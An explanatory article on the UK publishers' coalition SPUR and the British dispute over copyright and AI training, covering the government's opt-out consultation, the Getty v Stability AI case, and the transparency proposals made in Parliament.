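# The SPUR coalition and the UK debate on copyright and AI

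## What is SPUR, and what is the UK arguing about?

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) is a non-profit group of news publishers that develops technical standards and licensing frameworks for the use of journalism by AI. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and Telegraph Media Group launched it on 26 February 2026. By then, the UK had been arguing about copyright and AI for more than a year. The government had proposed relaxing copyright law so that companies could train AI systems on published work more freely, and publishers, musicians, authors and photographers objected.

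The five founders announced SPUR in an open letter, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* reprinted in full. The signatories were Tim Davie, director-general of the BBC; Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times; Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian; Anna Jones, chief executive of Telegraph Media Group; and David Rhodes, executive chairman of Sky News. They addressed the letter to "fellow leaders in global media" and used most of it to invite them to join, mentioning lawmakers only briefly near the end.

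The slogan, and possibly the idea, came from Slade. *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2025 he told a media conference run by Deloitte and Enders Analysis that a "kind of NATO for news" would help the industry. Bateson and Jones spoke on the same panel. Slade argued that every publisher was spending more each year, on its own, "in just trying to hold stuff back", and that they might as well pool some of the effort. Such pooling is unusual. CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), whose writer is a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, points out that the Guardian and the Telegraph are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and compete in most other respects.

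SPUR is a looser alliance than the NATO comparison suggests. It promises members "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships" in its *Frequently asked questions*, so an AI company can sign a deal with one member while another refuses. SPUR is not a collective licensing body, which grants permission on behalf of many owners at once, usually at a common rate, and shares out the money. At the launch, as Tobitt reported, two of the founders, the Guardian and the Financial Times, already had agreements with OpenAI and with Google, while the BBC and the Telegraph, also founders, had made no such deals.

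SPUR does not set prices either, but it intends to form a view on what charges should be based on. One possibility is pay-per-crawl, a charge each time a program copies a page. Another is pay-per-inference, a charge each time an AI system produces an output. If a company copies an article once, keeps the copy and uses it for 10,000 answers, it would be charged once under pay-per-crawl and 10,000 times under pay-per-inference.

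The founders paid all of SPUR's costs at first, and membership fees were to follow. In August 2026 SPUR was still working towards "formally establishing the coalition as a legal entity", according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. "Founding member" is a class of membership that carries higher fees and a seat on the board, as Press Gazette's *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* explains. The Belgian group Mediahuis, the French group CMA Media and the Associated Press all became founding members after the launch. The five original founders are the organisations whose heads signed the February letter.

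The newspapers' lobby in Westminster is the News Media Association (NMA), the trade body for UK news publishers, which campaigns on copyright separately from SPUR. SPUR's founders also speak for themselves. When the bosses of eight national newspapers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in October 2026, the chief executives of the Financial Times and the Guardian and the editor of The Daily Telegraph signed as representatives of their papers. A demand from the NMA or from one founder is therefore not necessarily a demand from SPUR.

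Much of the reporting on SPUR comes from organisations with a stake in it. The Irish Times' *UK media groups unite to tackle AI ‘scraping’ of journalism* is a syndicated Financial Times story, Manx Radio carried Sky News's own account of the launch, and Press Gazette, the trade title that has followed the coalition most closely, became an associate member in October 2026. These sources agree on dates and names, and their stake in SPUR is no reason to doubt those details, but it matters more when they describe the harm.

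### One article, from web page to chatbot

Most of the terms in the debate describe things that can happen to a single piece of journalism. Suppose the Financial Times publishes an investigation into a water company on a Monday morning.

Within minutes the page is reached by a crawler (also called a bot or scraper), a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. The newspaper's robots.txt file lists which pages crawlers may visit, but compliance is voluntary. The newspaper may not know who runs the crawler, or whether the copy will go into a search engine's index (which would send readers to the article) or an AI company's store of text.

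Suppose the investigation goes to an AI company, which adds it to an enormous collection of documents used for training. Training means adjusting an AI model's internal numbers by exposing it to very large amounts of text, images or other material. A language model predicts the next fragment of a passage, the software compares the prediction with what the journalist wrote, and it adjusts the numbers slightly so that similar predictions would be more accurate. It repeats this across the whole collection. The finished model does not contain the investigation as a file, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training material. The Financial Times will usually struggle to tell from the outside whether its article was included. The company may later fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on selected material, and that material could also include the article.

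Some months later a regulator fines the water company, and someone asks a chatbot what the directors had known. The model's numbers may retain little of the story, so the chatbot's software searches for the investigation and gives its text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or grounding, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and using them to write the answer. It does not depend on the earlier training, so a chatbot could have retrieved the article that same Monday, using a model whose training had ended long before.

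Training and retrieval may harm a news publisher in different ways. Training draws on the archive, and any single article hardly affects the result. Retrieval draws on a particular story, often a recent one, and someone who has read the chatbot's answer has less reason to open the page. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) links AI search answers to a loss of readers and cites a Reuters Institute figure of a 33% worldwide fall in visits from Google to publishers. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI answers rather than other influences on search traffic. But it does explain why SPUR lists "real-time grounding" alongside training among the uses that concern it, although much of the political argument has been about training alone.

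A licence, which is permission to use a work on stated terms, generally for money, would make any of these steps lawful. It can cover one step without covering the next. The New York Times agreed a licence with Amazon in May 2025 that covers two of them. According to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026), Amazon may show summaries and short excerpts of the newspaper's work in products such as its voice assistant Alexa, and may also train its models on that work.

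### The three questions in dispute

In a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the UK government favoured letting AI firms copy material without the owner's permission, within limits. It proposed to do this through a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Such analysis usually involves copying the material first, and a TDM exception makes that copying lawful. UK law already has a narrower exception that covers some AI training for research. When SPUR launched, The Irish Times reported that media groups feared ministers would widen the research exception as a concession to technology companies.

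The government's proposed exception would have let AI companies copy a work unless its owner opted out by reserving their rights. Where the law requires permission, an owner who does nothing has refused it, but the exception would have treated that owner as having agreed. Supporters could fairly say that publishers would still have been in control, since they could opt out. To keep its water investigation out of the exception, the Financial Times would have had to reserve its rights in a form that AI companies recognise, preferably before the crawler arrived. It has lawyers and engineers who could do that, but a weekly paper with four staff might never get round to it, and AI companies could then use its articles without permission. The effect of the opt-out depends heavily on whether reserving rights is cheap and reliable in practice, which is as much a technical matter as a legal one.

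A transparency duty is a legal obligation on AI firms to reveal what material they use, how they obtained it or which crawlers they run. People who call for "transparency" do not always want the same disclosures. New clauses that MPs proposed in May 2025, set out in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*, would have made companies name their crawlers. A bill that the Conservative MP Damian Hinds put forward in June 2026, working with the NMA, would similarly require bots visiting UK websites to declare who operates them, how to contact the operator and why they are collecting the content, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*. A publisher such as the Financial Times could use that information to block a crawler or ask its operator to pay.

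Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures, called instead for a duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. The newspaper would then learn, perhaps a year after the copying, that its investigation was in the collection. This would be far more useful in a lawsuit than a list of crawlers, but it would not stop the copying as it happens. It would probably also cost AI companies more to comply with, since a list of training documents is much longer than a list of crawlers.

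The answers depend on one another. A right to refuse is little use to a publisher that cannot find out who copied its work, and an opt-out is little use if nobody can check that it was followed. In their reply to Phelan's petition, ministers concede that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights", but they leave open whether the law should require it. Disclosure could help a publisher even if it loses on the permission question, because knowing which companies use its work most would help it decide where to reserve its rights and whom to approach about a licence.

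### Timeline, December 2024 to November 2026

- **17 December 2024:** The government opens its consultation on copyright and AI, with a TDM exception and an opt-out as its preferred plan. The consultation closes on 25 February 2025.
- **7 May 2025:** MPs propose new clauses to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would make AI firms identify their crawlers.
- **June 2025:** Slade calls for a "NATO for news".
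- **26 February 2026:** The five founders launch SPUR.
- **18 March 2026:** The government publishes its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, which section 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 obliged it to produce, and gives up its preference for the opt-out plan.
- **June 2026:** Hinds presents the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. As a private member's bill it comes from an individual MP and not from ministers, and Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues* calls government backing central to its chances. SPUR announces 30 new members.
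- **27 August 2026:** The government tells petitioners that it is still considering whether to create a statutory transparency duty.
- **October 2026:** SPUR presents a standard for tracking how AI systems use news, which Granger (2026), in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*, reports on the 2nd, and passes 80 members on the 12th. On the 16th, the day set for the second reading of Hinds's bill, Press Gazette reports the newspaper bosses' letter urging Burnham to support it.
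- **18 November 2026:** Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, notes that DMGT, the Daily Mail's owner, has joined SPUR's board.

SPUR can hardly take the credit for the government's change of position, which came twenty days after the coalition's launch. Ministers had already backed down from the opt-out plan in 2025 after an outcry across the creative industries, according to a Financial Times story about SPUR's launch, carried by The Irish Times. An attempt to agree a voluntary code between the two sides had also failed. The March 2026 report made the retreat official but offered no new plan. Seven months later, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for the creative industries that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". Her letter, House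 of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), opened by asking which minister was in charge of the subject, because a reorganisation of government departments had left this unclear to her.

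## What does UK copyright law say about AI and journalism today?

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a work's copyright owner control over certain acts, such as copying it, distributing copies and putting it online. Anyone else needs a licence to do these things, unless an exception in the Act applies. Under *Rights of Copyright Owner* (1999), the chapter of the Act that lists the restricted acts, using "any substantial part" of a work can also infringe. Judges look at the quality of the part more than its length, so there is no set number of words that is safe to copy.

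Parliament did not write these copyright rules with chatbots in mind. Whether an AI company needed a licence to use the Financial Times's water investigation depends on what it copied at each stage and in which country.

### Facts and wording

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a news article, where copyright covers the journalist's choice of words but another journalist may repeat the facts in another article.

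Suppose a newspaper reports that a water company's directors knew about a leak in March, and a chatbot repeats this in its own words. The chatbot's answer probably doesn't infringe copyright, even if the newspaper spent six months establishing the fact and nobody else had it. An answer that reproduced three of the article's paragraphs probably would. It is harder to say whether a close paraphrase that follows the article's order and borrows its better phrases would infringe.

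A good AI summary can draw readers away from a news publisher without copying a sentence. Publishers have a stronger copyright claim over what happens before the answer appears, when the AI company downloads the page, stores it and passes it to a model.

### Downloading, training and fine-tuning

Under section 17 of the Act, copying includes storing a work electronically in any medium, even briefly. An AI company that saves the investigation on a UK server has therefore made a copy and needs a licence, whatever it then does with the text and even if anyone can read the page for free.

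AI companies often use web pages that someone else has crawled. Common Crawl, for example, scrapes billions of pages and hosts the copies for others to download. Anyone who assembles such a collection in the UK will usually need a licence for the copying. Offering it to the public in the UK may also infringe section 20, which covers communicating a work to the public. An AI company that downloads the collection makes its own copies, so it needs a licence too.

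The company then pre-processes the text by removing duplicates and poor-quality pages and converting the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. A copy can take any material form, and the UK government says the crucial question is whether it keeps the original creative expression. In its example, a highly compressed image of a cartoon mouse is still a copy if it retains the creative choices in the shape of the ears and whiskers. Whether training on pictures involves such copies is arguable, because some systems train on a condensed version of an image's features. A tokenised article seems more clearly to be a copy, because software can turn it back into readable prose.

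Training makes further copies because the software repeatedly loads batches of text into the processors' memory. If this happens in the UK, the company needs a licence unless an exception applies. The same rule covers fine-tuning, which is more likely to happen in the UK. Many British start-ups fine-tune foreign models, and the UK government expects them to find it harder to move that work abroad. A London start-up that fine-tuned a model on the Financial Times's archive to sell investment advice would need the newspaper's permission.

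### Two exceptions that AI companies have cited

Some developers argue that existing exceptions already cover their training. One is for temporary copies. Under *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 28A* (1988), a copy must meet all of these conditions:

- It is temporary, and either transient or incidental.
- It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
- Its sole purpose is to enable a lawful use of the work, or an intermediary's transmission of the work between third parties.
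- It has no independent economic significance.

The usual example is a web browser, which has to copy a page to display it. *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd* (Stickler and Hopkins, 2013) describes news publishers' dispute over Meltwater, a monitoring service that supplied clients with headlines and extracts from newspaper websites. The Supreme Court thought that the copies a browser makes fall within section 28A.

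The copies that pass through a processor's memory during training somewhat resemble those a browser makes, but the copies in a training collection do not. A company may keep a collection for months or years and use it for several models, and such collections are bought and sold, so it is difficult to argue that the copies have no economic significance of their own. A developer could argue that analysing text is a lawful use because analysis is not a restricted act, but this only helps with copies that also meet the other conditions.

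The second exception is for research. *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 29A* (1988) allows someone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis solely for non-commercial research. They must acknowledge the source unless this is impossible, and they need the owner's permission to pass the copy to anyone else or use it for any other purpose. The law firm Bristows, in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), calls the exception "very narrowly circumscribed" and includes lawful access among its limits.

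The exception is strong, though, for the people it covers. A university linguist with a newspaper subscription could copy ten thousand articles to study how business journalists write about risk, and the publisher could not enforce a subscription term forbidding it. The exception does not cover a company training a chatbot for sale, because its purpose is commercial. Nor could the linguist give the company her copies, because that would infringe copyright. It is less clear whether she could train a model for her research and later sell it, because the restrictions apply to copies of the articles and a trained model may not contain any.

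### Copying outside the UK

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens normally applies. If an American company downloads the water investigation to a server in Virginia, US law determines whether the company needed permission, even though British journalists wrote the article for a British newspaper. Large AI firms said in response to the government's consultation that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States.

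US developers generally rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case, considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. The UK government counted more than 70 US copyright cases about AI by March 2026 and considered the law unsettled. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Westlaw, a legal database, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, so the companies behind the large chatbots can still argue that their position is different.

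Some countries have more permissive statutes. Singapore, for example, has an exception for computational analysis that covers commercial training and allows the use of pirated copies if the user did not know they were pirated.

A strict UK rule may therefore fail to cover the largest models but still bind smaller firms that cannot easily train abroad. British publishers can sue in the United States, but they would have to win under American law. Ministers have so far chosen not to legislate on models trained abroad.

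### Getty Images v Stability AI

UK law can reach copying done abroad in one way, when a company releases a finished product in the UK. Sections 22 and 23 of the Act make it unlawful for someone to import an "infringing copy" or deal in one commercially if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. A simple example of this "secondary infringement" would be importing a shipment of pirated books printed overseas. Under *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 27* (1988), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

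Getty Images, the picture agency, tried to apply this to an AI model when it sued Stability AI, a British company, over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes the argument as "a novel attempt to overcome the territoriality of infringement". The law firm adds that if the argument had succeeded, any generative model trained on unlicensed work could have been infringing when someone downloaded it in the UK.

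The facts were promising for Getty. Stability admitted using at least some of the agency's copyright works, and accepted that one large dataset contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites. But the case narrowed considerably during the trial in June 2025. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith handed down on 4 November, records the outcome of each claim.

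| Claim | What Getty alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability copied Getty's pictures unlawfully to develop the model | Getty dropped it, accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK |
| Outputs | The model generated images that infringed Getty's copyright | Getty dropped it after Stability blocked the prompts in question |
| Database right | Stability infringed the separate right that protects investment in a database | Getty dropped it, because it depended on the training and outputs claims |
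| Secondary infringement | Stability imported and distributed a model that was an infringing copy | The judge dismissed it |
| Trade marks | Some generated images carried Getty or iStock watermarks | Getty won in part, on examples from early versions |
| Passing off | The watermarks misled the public | The judge declined to rule |

On secondary infringement, the judge rejected Stability's argument that only a physical object could be an "article". She reasoned that Parliament had meant to cover electronic copies in any medium, and that courts should read the Act in light of later technology such as cloud storage. A model could therefore be an article, and downloading it in the UK counted as importing it. She found that many such downloads had taken place, perhaps millions.

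Getty lost on whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. It argued that developers had copied the pictures while making the model, but did not claim that the model contained them. The judge held that this was not enough, because an infringing copy has to contain a copy at some point. She relied on a 2004 case brought by Sony, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. Training on Getty's pictures had changed the numbers inside Stable Diffusion but, in her view, the model had never stored the pictures.

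The expert evidence partly supported her. One dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the early versions of the model took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. A file of that size could hold a few of the pictures but not all of them, and the experts agreed that the model could produce near-identical versions of some training images. Nobody produced evidence that it had done so with Getty's.

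Another of the judge's findings may matter more to newspapers. She held that providing Stable Diffusion through Stability's own website could not amount to secondary infringement, even if Getty was right about everything else, because the model ran on servers abroad and users never received a copy. Many people use chatbots this way, so a win for Getty on appeal would mostly affect models that people can download.

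Getty also struggled to prove ownership. It failed to establish its title to two of the sample pictures, and seven of the contributor licences the judge examined were not exclusive. Someone with a non-exclusive licence usually cannot sue for infringement. A newspaper that prints agency photographs and freelance articles could have the same difficulty.

The judge called her findings on Getty's trade mark claim "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty told Press Gazette that the ruling on that claim was "a significant win for intellectual property owners".

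In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a High Court ruling of 16 December, the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement because "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the question. She also wanted the court's order to record that Getty had abandoned its training and outputs claims, so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them. The case therefore leaves open whether unlicensed training in the UK infringes copyright, although the wording of section 17 strongly suggests that it does.

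Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The law firm Mills & Reeve said the arguments would probably centre on whether an infringing copy must be an actual copy, and whether the High Court was right that Stable Diffusion contained no actual copies. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

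### Memorised lyrics in Munich

In Germany, the Munich Regional Court reached a very different result when GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright. The company's model had reproduced the lyrics in its answers, and the court treated this as evidence that the model had memorised them. A model memorises a passage when it retains the specific text instead of only general patterns, usually because the passage appeared many times in its training material.

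The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show the court that the model reproduced its members' lyrics, whereas Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain its pictures. The Munich decision does not bind British judges, but Mills & Reeve suggest that it could interest them. Even on the High Court's reasoning, a model that contained a copy of an article could be an infringing copy. The UK government accepts that the outcome may differ in a case with better evidence.

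A publisher would have to find that evidence by getting a model to reproduce its work. The Publishers Association, which represents book and journal publishers, told the consultation about a model that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Such evidence is probably harder to get for news articles, with some exceptions. A model is more likely to memorise an agency report that two hundred websites have carried than an investigation behind a single paywall. Newspapers are therefore probably least likely to find evidence for the exclusives they most want to protect.

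### Retrieval, answers and what publishers can enforce

Retrieval-augmented generation avoids many of these problems. When a chatbot's software fetches the water investigation to answer a question, it makes a new copy, so it does not matter where the company trained the model or whether the model memorised anything. If that copying happens in the UK, section 17 applies and the operator needs a licence, unless an exception covers the copying. The publisher may also have better evidence, since its server logs can record a visit and the answer may link to the article.

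One defence would be the temporary copies exception, which is more plausible here than in training because the software may discard the text within seconds. But the operator would have to show that the copy had no independent economic significance, which is difficult if the operator is selling the answers. Some services also search a stored index, which is hard to call temporary if it is kept for weeks.

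An AI company could also claim an implied licence, which is permission the law infers from the circumstances. The UK government gives the example of someone who emails a company and can expect it to store and search the message. The AI company might argue that a newspaper has agreed to something similar by letting search engines index its pages. The newspaper could reply that it agreed to appear in a list of links, not to have its journalism turned into an answer. This reply would be much stronger if the newspaper had instructed AI crawlers not to access its site.

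Section 17 applies only to copying in the UK. It covers an article that software copies in London but not one it copies in Dublin, even though a reader in Manchester would not notice the difference. The publisher may be unable to tell where the copying took place.

If the answer itself repeats a substantial part of the article, it may infringe under section 17, as a copy, or under section 20, as a communication to the public. The operator and the user can both be liable, for instance if the user asked for the full text of an article behind a paywall. Because the answer appears on a screen in the UK, the publisher would have a better argument that the infringement happened there, wherever the servers are. The EU's highest court is considering a related question, and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 one of the court's advisers suggested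 Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers. The article describes this as a signal to stop AI systems reproducing news articles. The opinion binds neither that court nor British ones. An operator may in any case block the offending prompts, as Stability did, which stops the copying but leaves the publisher without payment.

A British publisher suing in the UK today would probably have the strongest case against a firm that fetches its articles or fine-tunes a model on them in the UK, or one whose chatbot repeats them at length. It would have a much weaker case against a company that trained a model on its archive in the United States and whose chatbot runs on servers abroad and paraphrases the articles.

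## How did the opt-out exception become the government's proposal?

The opt-out exception was a second attempt at the same reform. In June 2022 a Conservative government announced an exception that would have let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose, with no way for copyright owners to refuse. Ministers abandoned that plan seven months later and spent the following year trying to get publishers and AI companies to agree a voluntary code. Those talks also failed. The Labour government that followed revived the exception in its December 2024 consultation and added an opt-out.

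### The 2022 plan

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright, asked for views on data mining between October 2021 and January 2022. Ministers then chose the most permissive option on its list, as the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in its briefing *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining*.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* announced on 28 June 2022 that anyone with lawful access to a work would be able to analyse it by computer without asking the owner again. Publishers could still charge for access, but could no longer "charge extra specifically for the ability to mine" their work. An AI company with a subscription to the Financial Times could therefore have copied its articles for training and paid nothing more. The Guardian's website is free to read, so it would have had no subscription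 price to raise in response.

Academics as well as technology companies stood to gain. Research Libraries UK welcomed the plan because it would let academics use new mining techniques. Ministers also presented it as a benefit of leaving the EU, since the UK could now write its own copyright rules.

Musicians, publishers and other copyright owners objected strongly. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the IPO to pause the changes "immediately", according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. On 1 February George Freeman, the science minister, told MPs that the government would not go ahead. He said that he and Julia Lopez, a culture minister, had agreed that the proposals "were not correct", and that officials should have found out how strongly people felt before announcing them.

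Freeman also told MPs that the proposals came out after he had left the government, during "a period of some turmoil". But the June 2022 press release quotes him as science minister, promising that the new rules would "act as a catalyst for our innovators".

He still defended the reasons for the plan, saying that the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all allowed more data mining than the UK, and that researchers often could not find out whom to ask for permission to use online material. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP who had chaired the Commons culture committee, replied that no other country's exception was as wide as the one ministers had proposed. Collins said the closest was Singapore's, and that Singapore was "not a net exporter of music".

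Freeman told MPs that any new plan would have to let people "just opt out" and let others license their work for payment. He was thinking mainly of individual artists who did not want their image turned into an avatar. Labour later proposed much the same options for every copyright owner in its consultation.

### The voluntary code

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended that ministers clarify how intellectual property law applied to generative AI. They accepted his recommendation in March 2023 and decided to try a code of practice first. According to the UK government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), the code was meant to make data-mining licences easier to obtain while protecting copyright owners. Freeman (2023) promised the code by the summer in *Copyright*, a written answer that May.

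The IPO's working group first met on 5 June 2023. Wolters Kluwer's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Stability AI among the group's members, along with UK Music, Getty Images and the BBC, which later helped found SPUR. The group was meant to agree on good practice, two years before Getty and Stability faced each other at trial in the High Court.

Signing the code would have been voluntary, but ministers said they could legislate if the talks failed. That threat may not have helped much, because a company that expected a generous exception from Parliament had little reason to concede more in the talks. The same was true of a publisher that expected Parliament to protect its copyright.

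In February 2024 UK ministers conceded in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the working group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code". Copyright owners wanted to keep control of their work, and AI developers wanted easy access to a wide range of high-quality material. Ministers promised further proposals but lost the general election that July before legislating.

### The four options

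Labour's answer was the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the consultation paper of 17 December. Ministers wrote in its foreword that the status quo "cannot continue", and set three objectives against which they would judge any reform:

- **Control:** Copyright owners should be able to control how AI models use their work, license that use and seek payment for it.
- **Access:** AI developers should be able to train on large volumes of online material easily and lawfully.
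- **Transparency:** The law should be clear, and people should be able to find out more about what AI developers train on and what their models produce.

They then compared four options.

| Option | What it would have meant | Ministers' assessment in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Do nothing | Copyright and related laws would stay as they were | It would prolong the legal uncertainty for both sides |
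| 1: Strengthen copyright, requiring licensing in all cases | AI firms would need an express licence to train on copyright works in the UK, and firms serving the UK could not avoid this by training abroad | It would give owners more control, but make the UK less competitive and perhaps keep some of the most capable models out |
| 2: A broad data mining exception | Anyone could mine works for any purpose without permission, with few or no restrictions | It would help AI developers, but owners could not control or charge for the use |
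| 3: A data mining exception with opt-out and transparency measures | Anyone could mine works they had lawful access to, for any purpose, unless the owner had reserved their rights | It could meet all three objectives |

Option 2 was close to the plan that Freeman had withdrawn. Option 3 kept its main features, including permission for commercial use and the requirement of lawful access, but let copyright owners opt out. For work published online, they would have to opt out in a form that software could read.

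Ministers did not want to leave the matter to the courts under option 0, because litigation would take years and might never settle it. The Getty case later supported this concern, as Getty dropped its claim about training and the court never ruled on it. Ministers thought option 1 might not produce more licences, because AI companies could go on training in the United States or the EU. They doubted that option 2, an unlimited exception, would be compatible with the UK's international obligations.

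Ministers argued that option 3 would create a market. In their example, a news publisher "might routinely reserve rights in its publications" and then negotiate licences with the companies that wanted them. AI developers could use other material, which ministers expected to be "usually lower value", without asking. Ministers also liked the similarity to EU law, since many companies already had to comply with the opt-out there.

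By this account, the Financial Times would lose little, since it could reserve its rights and go on selling licences. AI companies would benefit mostly from the work of people who did not opt out, which made it hard for option 3 to give owners control and developers access. Developers would gain little if almost everyone opted out, but if hardly anyone did, owners would be nearly as exposed as under option 2.

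Ministers had little evidence that the market would appear. They acknowledged that the EU's opt-out was inconsistent in practice and that it was unclear how far it had increased licensing. They promised not to introduce the exception without measures to make opting out easy and AI developers more transparent. Some publishers might have accepted the plan if those measures had already existed, but ministers were asking them to support an exception before anyone knew how the opt-out would work.

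In the consultation's first question, the government asked whether people agreed that option 3 was the most likely to meet the objectives, and in the second, it asked which option they preferred.

### The 11,520 responses

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. It reported in March 2026 that 81% (about 9,300) preferred option 1, 10% preferred option 0 and 3% (about 350) preferred option 3, the government's own plan. These percentages cover both online and emailed responses, and officials recorded the preferences in emails where they could.

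The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), published three months earlier, gave slightly different figures: 88% for option 1, 7% for option 0, 3% for option 3 and 0.5% for option 2. It counted only the online responses. Adding the emails probably reduced the share for option 1 because many did not name an option.

Neither set of figures is a representative measure of opinion, because people chose whether to respond. Those who feared losing their income had a much stronger reason to do so than those who might eventually benefit from better chatbots. More than 3,000 responses followed templates distributed by campaigning organisations and individuals, and officials counted each one separately. One template argued that option 3 "would disproportionately harm small creators", who were the least likely to reserve their rights.

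The shares therefore reflect how well each side mobilised as well as what people thought. A template response can still be sincere, and the templates alone cannot explain the result. If 3,000 template responses had all favoured option 1 and officials had discarded them, option 1 would still have had about 74% of the remaining responses. The mix of people who took part probably distorted the shares more. Most responses came from the creative industries, which strongly opposed option 3. Most of the technology sector's responses favoured option 2 or option 3, though some AI developers opposed option 3 because they thought too many owners would opt out.

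Many of the 81% who chose option 1 were content with copyright law as it stood, but wanted AI companies to obey it and wanted transparency rules that would make it easier to enforce. They largely agreed with the 10% who chose option 0 about whether AI companies should need permission. The Society of Authors said the consultation itself was "creating uncertainty" and so harming the market for licences.

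About 80 officials read the responses without using AI, as ministers had promised. They got a clear picture of who opposed option 3 and why, but learned much less about how an opt-out would affect licensing or investment.

### Make It Fair

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, almost every UK daily newspaper gave its front page and the top of its website to the "Make It Fair" campaign (Maher, 2025, *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition*). Regional dailies also carried it, and weekly papers followed over the next week.

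The common cover accused the government of wanting to help "big tech platforms" use British work "without our permission or payment", according to the campaign's press release, reproduced in *Make It Fair* by ALPSP, a publishers' association. That sentence left out the opt-out, so a reader who saw nothing else would have thought ministers were proposing option 2. The campaigners could reply that an opt-out nobody can use amounts to the same thing, as some respondents to the consultation argued. But that was a prediction about how the opt-out would work, and the cover presented it as a fact about the plan.

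Two of SPUR's future founders, the Guardian and the Telegraph, took part under their own names. City AM's *UK newspapers join creative industry in protest against AI copyright plans* notes that the Guardian ran the campaign's front page. The Telegraph added an editorial line, which InPublishing reprinted: "While over-regulation will kill AI, a free-for-all is reckless." It also told readers, wrongly, that owners "would need a licence to opt out". In fact, the AI company would have needed a licence once an owner had opted out. The BBC and Sky News, as broadcasters, had no front pages, and the Financial Times put its objections to ministers in a response to the consultation.

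Owen Meredith, chief executive of the NMA, launched the campaign. Its aim was political, and the newspapers asked readers to write to their MPs. It was separate from SPUR, which was formed a year later. The consultation was closing at midnight, so the front pages came too late to change its results much, but Parliament was already considering a bill that opponents of the plan could amend.

### Baroness Kidron and the Data (Use and Access) Bill

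The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a wide-ranging government bill about how organisations share and use data. It did not contain the opt-out exception, although PC Gamer's *Widespread theft* described it as if it did. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, tried to use the bill to impose a transparency duty on AI companies before ministers had decided what to do about the exception.

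Her amendments went through several versions. The one PC Gamer quotes would have obliged ministers to make regulations requiring companies to publish information for copyright owners. The information would have covered the text and data used in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, "or any other data input to the AI model". A newspaper could have used it to learn whether a model had trained on its archive and whether a chatbot was fetching its articles to answer questions.

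The amendment's supporters wanted it to make existing copyright law easier to enforce. It would not have changed who needed permission to copy what, and the duty would have been just as useful alongside an opt-out. Ministers agreed with much of this in principle, and had called greater transparency "a prerequisite" for their own plan.

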